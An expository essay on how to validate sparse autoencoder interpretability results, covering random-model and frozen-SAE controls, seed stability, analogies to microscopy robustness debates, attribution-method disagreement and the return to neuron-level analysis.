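A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs more than one kind of blank, because every SAE result depends on two trained networks, the language model and the SAE itself. Researchers can randomize the language model to learn how much of a result depends on what the model learned, and randomize the SAE to learn how much depends on what the SAE picked up from the model. Each control leaves something in place that could still produce a high score.

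| What researchers randomize | What could still produce a high score |
|---|---|
| The language model's weights | Regularities in the text, such as which word is present |
| The vector for each incoming token | Structure that the trained model creates out of noise |
| The directions in the SAE's decoder | Whatever the SAE's encoder learned |
| The SAE's encoder | Random mixtures of the model's real activations |

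Heap and colleagues ran the controls in the first two rows, and Korznikov and colleagues ran versions of the other two.

### Randomizing the language model

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from before training as well as after it. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs had 64 latents for each activation dimension, with 32 active at a time. They made random versions of each model in three ways:

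- They took the published weights from before training.
- They filled every weight matrix of the trained model with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model.

These versions differ in how blank they are. The version that keeps the trained embeddings also keeps part of what the model learned, because trained embeddings tend to give related words similar vectors. The size of the weights seems to matter too. On several measures, the noise-filled models resembled the trained model more than the untrained originals did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights.

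A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents from each SAE after reading the passages on which each latent was most active. It was then given new passages with some tokens marked and had to judge, using only the description, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The SAE's score is the AUROC on this task, so 0.5 is chance.

For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control with noise in place of token vectors stayed near 0.5. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed in larger models. The scores also did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time was clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard SAE, but its latents scored about as well.

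One latent from a fully randomized model was most active on passages about Starkville in Mississippi, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and the Marvel character Tony Stark. The only active token in these passages was "Stark", but the Llama model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. A poor description can lower the score of a simple latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the general point that this kind of scoring can't easily separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the latent.

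### Latents that respond to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t in its top passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

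This measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained models, but it was generally lower in the random versions and did not rise in this way. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, likewise found that single-token latents were concentrated in the first layer.

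A latent that is active on an arbitrary mix of tokens also has high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The noise control had the highest entropy and the lowest scores. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had a group of latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

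An average score can hide a group of latents that a trained model has and a random one lacks. Suppose that 90% of a random model's latents respond to a single token and score 0.9, while the rest respond to a jumble of inputs and score 0.6. In a trained model, suppose that only 40% respond to a single token, again scoring 0.9, while the other 60% respond to abstract concepts and score 0.85. Both models average 0.87, although most of the trained model's latents have no counterpart in the random one.

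Critics raised this objection soon after the results appeared. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that the scores were similar because a language model can very easily describe and predict a latent that responds to one token. The thread also cites Leo Gao, who extended SAEs to GPT-4 and blamed the way researchers evaluate them. Heap and colleagues do not really disagree. They allow that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average scores do not show it.

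Entropy is a rough measure of abstraction because it counts tokens and ignores context. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. These latents have almost no entropy, but a network has to use the surrounding text to tell the contexts apart.

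### How structure gets through a random network

It may seem odd that a network with random weights gives an SAE anything to find. For a single layer without a nonlinearity, the reason is simple algebra. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few concept directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list that is mostly zeros. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

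Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z stays the same. An SAE that could recover z from the input has a good chance of recovering it from the output. In a language model, z could be as simple as a list showing which word is present.

Real layers also have nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with ReLUs. An SAE could represent the outputs of these networks fairly sparsely even when the inputs were pure Gaussian noise. Random networks might therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserving structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia results. The noise control suggests that the text matters more for the interpretability scores, because the Llama model could not describe the latents from a trained network given noise. But that control used trained weights, so it doesn't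 show what a random network would do with noise.

### One-layer and game-playing networks

Earlier blank controls had favoured SAEs. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model and made a blank by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. Many latents from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and Bricken and colleagues could not find a sensible interpretation for them. The researchers concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone would produce. This agrees with the later entropy results and with the finding that the scores separate trained from random networks better when the networks are small.

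Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They trained SAEs on two networks, one that had learned chess and one that had learned the board game Othello, both from written lists of moves. The lists never state where the pieces are, so the networks have to work that out. The researchers defined board properties in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3", and scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all the properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the most precise latents together recover the whole position.

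| Network | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The reconstruction scores are better evidence than the coverage scores. Over a game of Othello, each colour holds roughly a quarter of the squares on average. A detector that always answers "yes" to a property that is true a quarter of the time has an F1 score of 2 × 0.25/1.25, or 0.4. The random network's coverage of 0.27 is below this baseline, so it is not evidence that the network represents the board, and the trained network's 0.52 is only 0.12 above it.

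Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. In language, many concepts are rare and have their own word, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare and does not correspond to any one move in the text. The scoring also differed, because the Llama model could describe whatever pattern a latent followed, including a single word, while Karvonen and colleagues chose their properties beforehand, and those properties could not be read directly from the text. A random network can pass on words, but it is very unlikely to compute a knight's position from a list of moves.

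### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The encoder again trains as usual.
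- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the level at which each latent becomes active.

The researchers compared the SAEs on three main tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini read a description of a latent and predicted whether the latent was active in each of 100 passages, half of which activated it. For probing, the researchers picked the single latent that best distinguished two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately a classifier could sort new texts using only that latent. For causal editing, they exchanged latent values between words, for instance to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success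 at leaving the others unchanged.

In the main results, the blank with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. The blank with a strictly frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for full training. The table gives the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time.

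| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single blank matched the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. The strictly frozen blanks had much lower reconstruction quality and were clearly worse at causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, which is still a surprisingly large share for latents that respond to random mixtures of activations.

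Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the blanks "match" fully trained SAEs. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, they ran 30 comparisons on each measure, with three training runs per SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three runs, the tests had little power, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two kinds of SAE performed equally well.

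The probing score of 0.69 also comes from a dictionary that contained some information about the model before training began, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. When they drew the directions evenly from all possibilities, the score was 0.67.

The causal editing scores are also hard to interpret, because an edit that changes nothing averages 0.5. It gets 0 for the fact it should have changed and full marks for leaving the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one version of an SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely in all three training runs, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. At those two layers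 the test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a useless one, so similar scores there are little evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight constraint, but it is a loose one in a space with many dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B layer, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any chosen concept direction is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. Now let d₀ be the starting direction of a latent and u any direction perpendicular to it. The constraint allows the latent to move to

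d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

If u is the concept direction, the latent's similarity to it has risen from 0 to 0.6. Training could therefore turn every latent substantially towards a meaningful direction without breaking the rule.

Korznikov and colleagues give a calculation that seems to rule this out. They show that the probability of a given concept direction being within 0.8 of any starting point is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, so the SAE almost certainly can't point a latent exactly at the concept. The result still allows a latent to point partly at it, and most real SAE latents may be no more exact than that.

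They also tried tighter constraints, which make the soft-frozen decoder a better blank.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest possible share of a new direction | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Even at 0.95, a latent can become about fifteen times as similar to a concept as a random direction typically is, so the SAEs in this table are closer to handicapped versions of a trained SAE than to blanks. The results still count against the tests, because tightening the constraint lowered the explained variance by a tenth of the total variance but lowered probing and causal editing scores much less. Scores on a test of whether an SAE has found the right directions should fall more when the directions have less freedom to move.

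An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen design. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. They describe the paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

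### Shuffled and fully random dictionaries

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder can affect these scores only by changing what the encoder learns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) demonstrated this with a different pair of blanks. He took an SAE that Google DeepMind had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights throughout and set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the original.

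| SAE | Interpretability | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Fully random | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Shuffling made no difference to interpretability or probing, so neither can be evidence that a decoder's directions are right. Causal editing does use the decoder, and its score collapsed. (It can fall below 0.5 if the SAE spoils the facts that the edit should have left alone.)

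The fully random SAE did worse than the original on every test, by far more than the variation between repeated runs. This is the best evidence so far that the standard tests respond to something SAEs learn. However, the random SAE's probing accuracy was still about two-thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the original's score. Chanin warns that someone who saw only its score might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE. The underlying language model was fully trained, and among 16,384 random mixtures of its activations, a few will track almost any property they carry.

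Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and estimated that two single runs of one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so it can't show whether full training helped.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek, 2026) also supports the complaint about interpretability scores. Jedryszek added a small penalty on the weights of SAEs for the smallest Pythia model. Steering the model with individual latents then succeeded about twice as often, and more latents reappeared when training started from a different random point, but the average interpretability score hardly changed.

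A random dictionary can also serve as the blank when researchers use an SAE for a particular task and care more about the task result than a general score. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match symbols, on data that included two collections of formal mathematics, and gave more weight to rarely active latents. Because that weighting might have worked equally well with any sparse code, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width, 131,072 latents. They decided in advance that their claim about SAEs would stand if the learned latents did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and that they would credit the weighting instead if the random latents were within noise of the learned ones on at least 8. They concluded that the learned latents were responsible for the result.

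Matching a random dictionary to a learned one is difficult. In that experiment the averages were close, with about 123 random latents and 128 learned latents active per token. But half of the tokens activated 50 or fewer random latents, and 11% of the random latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. The random dictionary was therefore at a disadvantage on many tokens, and some of the learned dictionary's lead could come from its more even activity rather than the concepts it had learned.

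## Changing the preparation and comparing independent methods

A blank control applies the same method to a sample without the structure of interest. Microscopists also examine the same specimen with a different method, because an artifact of one technique should disappear under another. Interpretability researchers can make a change as small as using a new random seed or as large as using a different kind of tool. In both cases, agreement is useful evidence only if the two methods were unlikely to produce the same error.

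### Dense bodies in blood platelets

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who based it on his first experience in a laboratory. *Microscopes* (Hacking, 1983) describes small dots visible in blood platelets under a low-power electron microscope. Biologists call them dense bodies because they stop electrons without any stain. The dots moved and changed as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they were important to the blood, but they might have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

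Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor, expected to prove that it was. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a capital letter in each square and photographed them in the electron microscope. He then chose slices with striking arrangements of dots and prepared them for fluorescence microscopy, which records light that the specimen itself gives off. The letters let him find the same piece of the same cell. The dots were in exactly the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes of examining them Skaer knew he had been wrong.

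Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common. If the dots were artifacts, two unrelated processes would have repeatedly produced the same false pattern, which Hacking calls a "preposterous coincidence". The argument depends on the grid as much as on the physics. Suppose a grid square has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each technique puts false dots in five of them at random. Both pictures will contain five dots, but the dots will match exactly only about once in 75 million tries.

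Hacking considers such agreement an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. A driver who sees dark patches on a hot road, always in the same place from several viewpoints, will conclude that they are puddles and may still be wrong. Skaer's platelet test also showed less than people sometimes infer from it. It ruled out artifacts from the electron microscope, but not from cutting and mounting. Both pictures came from the same slices, so anything those steps had added would have appeared in both.

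### The dispute over the mesosome

Philosophers call agreement between independent methods robustness, and the mesosome is their standard hard case. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed there. For fifteen years, microscopists had prepared bacteria with a variety of techniques and read the results as evidence for mesosomes, before concluding that mesosomes were artifacts of those techniques. Rasmussen also thought that microscopists had judged experiments by their results. Harry Collins had described the same circular reasoning in research on gravitational waves, where researchers needed a good detector to learn the right answer but judged whether a detector was good by whether it gave that answer.

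Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, used the same episode to answer Rasmussen. She argued that experimenters had used, or could have used, agreement between methods to refute the mesosome. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disputed her history and doubted that robustness is worth much. On his account, microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they decided which procedure was most trustworthy and believed what it showed. In a 2014 book, he extended the argument to atoms and dark matter. He argued there that nobody has clearly explained what makes two methods independent, and that a scientist with a best method can ignore the others.

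The philosopher Jacob Stegenga rejects this advice. Suppose one small randomized trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large case-control studies, which compare patients without assigning the treatment, find that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor who ignored the case-control studies would be throwing away evidence, even though many people think randomized trials are the better method. Stegenga also defends the probabilistic case for robustness against Hudson's objection that it makes a second witness no more useful than hearing the first one again. Once a witness has made a report, the probability that they made it is 1, so repeating it adds nothing. A separate witness's report does add support, because that witness might have said something else.

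Stegenga seems right about the general principle, and his conclusion that robustness is useful but fallible fits the mesosome case well. But Hudson may be closer to what changed microbiologists' minds. They had a reason to trust rapid freezing that did not depend on mesosomes, since yeast could keep growing after it was frozen and thawed. Such independent evidence offers a way out of the circle Rasmussen described. Nanninga's experiment isolated the effect of the fixative, so it did more than add another technique to the count.

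A simple calculation shows how fifteen years of agreement could be such weak evidence. Suppose each technique always shows a structure that is present, and falsely shows it 20% of the time when it is absent. If the odds that the structure is real start even, one positive result raises them to 5 to 1, and each further positive result from an independent technique multiplies them by 5. But suppose instead that most of the errors have a common cause. There is a 15% chance that a step shared by all the techniques creates the structure in every specimen, and the other errors arise independently. Each technique still has a 20% false positive rate.

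| Techniques that agree | Odds if errors are independent | Odds if most errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.8 million to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |

The odds in the last column can never rise above 1/0.15, however many techniques a laboratory tries. Microscopists who changed the stain, the resin or the species of bacterium got more pictures of mesosomes, but they were still using chemical fixation. Even two methods that look very different are therefore poor checks on each other if they share the step that might be at fault. To judge whether they do, a researcher has to know something about how each method fails.

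### New random seeds

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a new random seed changes very little of the preparation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They matched the encoders and the decoders separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

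Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, but only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% on GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalizes the size of activations. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design than with SAEs that cap the number of active latents. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

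Each run may sample a different part of what the network contains. Many unshared latents had convincing descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. However, latents from random networks can also score well on this kind of test.

Equal sampling can't fully explain this, though. With nine runs, if every latent in one run had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% were missing, so some latents must reappear almost always and others almost never.

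Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained one with a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75% of runs, but few latents were near it, since many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity.

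Even an unstable latent may come from something stable. Suppose one run finds four latents along four perpendicular axes, and another run finds these four directions in the same space:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every direction in the second set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis, so no latent passes the 0.7 threshold and the measured overlap is zero. Yet the two sets span the same space. An SAE will usually learn one set if the data are sparse along it. Otherwise, which set it learns may depend on the seed.

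Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. The directions of the unstable latents in one run approximated the space covered by those in another. The size of that space weakens this evidence, because by their measure it took up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two unrelated spaces that large would overlap a good deal anyway. Their more persuasive evidence is a classifier trained to identify the unstable latents of one run from their directions alone, which did nearly as well on a run it was not trained on.

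A shared seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the group's good results depended on the shared seed.

### Errors that survive a change of seed

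Retraining from a new seed changes neither the loss nor the data, so it can't expose an error that comes from either. Absorption is one such error, and a badly chosen sparsity setting can produce another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with 11 active at a time on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active latents learned the concepts. When the limit was five, the SAE mixed correlated concepts together, which lowered its loss. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the true directions under the same limit.

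They also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the exact solution, and it still drifted into mixtures. The correlations in the data determine which concepts get mixed, so runs with different seeds should tend to make similar mistakes. As with hedging, negatively correlated concepts enter with a minus sign, so a latent for French poetry might include the Harry Potter concept with a negative weight.

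Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly by measuring how similar an SAE's decoder directions are, since directions that mix the same concepts will resemble each other. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probing accuracy peaked near the same value. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The measure is better for ruling out settings that are far too low than for finding the best one, because the similarity sometimes barely changes over a wide range of settings.

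A researcher who wanted reproducible latents would instead allow fewer of them to be active. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a similar effect when they paraphrased passages on which a latent was active and checked whether it stayed active. The rate at which rarely active latents in GPT-2 stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the limit rose from 32 to 128 active latents, while the size of the dictionary made little difference.

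The SAEs in that experiment keep only the highest-scoring latents, so a higher limit adds latents that score just above the cutoff. A small change in wording can push one of these below a competitor. In one SAE, 94% of the latents nearest the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Choosing the sparsity setting that makes latents most repeatable would therefore lead to a low limit, and might produce mixtures that reappear reliably. The experiments used different models and dictionaries, so they don't establish that this happens at any particular setting, but they give good reason not to use stability as a measure of correctness.

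The size of the dictionary also affects which latents an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2, from 768 latents to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding latents that had a close counterpart usually made it worse, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice.

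Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours using nine latents, one for each combination, because only one then needs to be active.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The new SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

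This is suggestive, but one SAE is hardly an independent check on another. An SAE fits a sparse set of parts whether or not the network has them, and this one left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives stronger evidence that no dictionary is both complete and made of simple units. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

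### Changing the text

Researchers can also keep the network and the unit of study the same and change the inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences from different datasets most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

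With any one of these collections, a researcher would have given a neuron a clear label with confidence. The researchers annotated 25 neurons by looking at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether these were the top sentences from one collection or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random samples. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so the patterns were no evidence that the neurons were special. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

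Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and nearby sentences tend to resemble each other. The sentences farthest along any direction in one region are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, but this need not be what the direction means in other regions, and adding more sentences from Quora would only have strengthened the label about songs.

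SAEs are exposed to this source of error twice, because researchers use text to train the dictionary and again to label its latents. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites Kissane and colleagues (2024) for the claim that SAEs depend heavily on their training text. Retraining an SAE on the same collection, or labeling its latents from the same passages, does not remove this source of error.

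### Disagreement among attribution maps

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a refused loan application in which the applicant's bankruptcy favoured refusal according to one method and approval according to another.

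Most of them paid more attention to the top five or ten inputs than to the exact scores, so one of the researchers' measures of agreement is

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

This measure needs a baseline, since two random lists of length k from n inputs share k/n of their entries on average. With ten inputs and lists of five, an agreement of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a later review of the field, puts the median rank correlation in that study below 0.5, for methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

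Methods often disagree without conflicting because they measure different things. For example, the score f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ has a gradient of (3, 1) at the input (1, 5), so it is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, 5), so x₂ contributed more relative to a baseline of (0, 0). Relative to a baseline of (0, 4), the contributions are 3 and 1, so x₁ contributed more. All three results are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same output, baseline, path and way of altering the input.

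Other papers reach similar conclusions. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement between explanations in terms of how methods handle missing inputs and interactions between inputs, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, stresses that changing the settings of a single method can also change the result, and adds that methods in close agreement may be "jointly wrong". Results can also depend on the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which the method with the most repeatable maps on one network performed differently on another.

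*Feature salience* (2026) reports an apparent error shared by attribution methods. The researchers added watermarks to images and measured how much importance various methods gave them. Watermarks raised the measured importance under the ordinary colour encoding. When the researchers inverted the encoding, so that the watermarks had low pixel values, most methods gave them less importance, even though inversion does not change what a watermark reveals about the right answer. Most of the methods agreed with each other, but they were apparently responding to brightness. The researchers found that other factors also affected the attribution maps.

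Methods that use gradients are especially likely to fail together. In the earlier example, the score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the input is x = 3. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, while Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Method | What it reads | Attribution to x |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope at 3 | 0 |
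| Gradient times input | The slope at 3 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, small alterations | Slopes near 3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | Slopes from 0 to 3 | 1 |
| Replacing x with 0 | The score at 3 and at 0 | 1 |

By majority vote, x contributed nothing, though the score would be 0 without it. The three methods in the majority effectively count as one, because they all depend on the slope at the same point. The other two are better checks on these three, but not on each other, because both depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 2, both would also give 0, and all five methods would agree.

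### Neurons in place of latents

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the SAE may often be an unnecessary preparation step. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. One of these, which Cammarata helped describe in 2020, is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

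The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. This is an important result about how to build interpretable networks. But the improvements change the network itself, which is the specimen here, and not just the preparation, so the result can't show that the original neurons were easy to interpret all along. Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty to the original architecture, and says weak tools made it look worse.

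For language models, the most useful change was to examine what a neuron adds to the model's running computation as well as what makes it active, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the Gospel author's name and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

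A neuron's output direction is a fixed set of weights, so unlike the labels in the BERT experiment, it does not change with the choice of text. Shone and Dunlap list that experiment among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, but it was never strong evidence against the units they study. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" for a single coordinate of BERT's final activation vector, whereas the 2026 studies examine hidden units inside MLP layers. Reading the outputs involves other choices, since researchers need a tool to translate each direction into words and have to decide which concepts count as unrelated.

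*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activity is predictable. The paper includes random directions as a baseline, the control that had undermined the labels in BERT. Cammarata is one of its authors, so the essay and the paper are not independent evidence. Anthropic's study is a better check, but it also judges a neuron largely by its role in producing the output. If that standard is too generous, the conclusions of all three will be wrong in the same direction.

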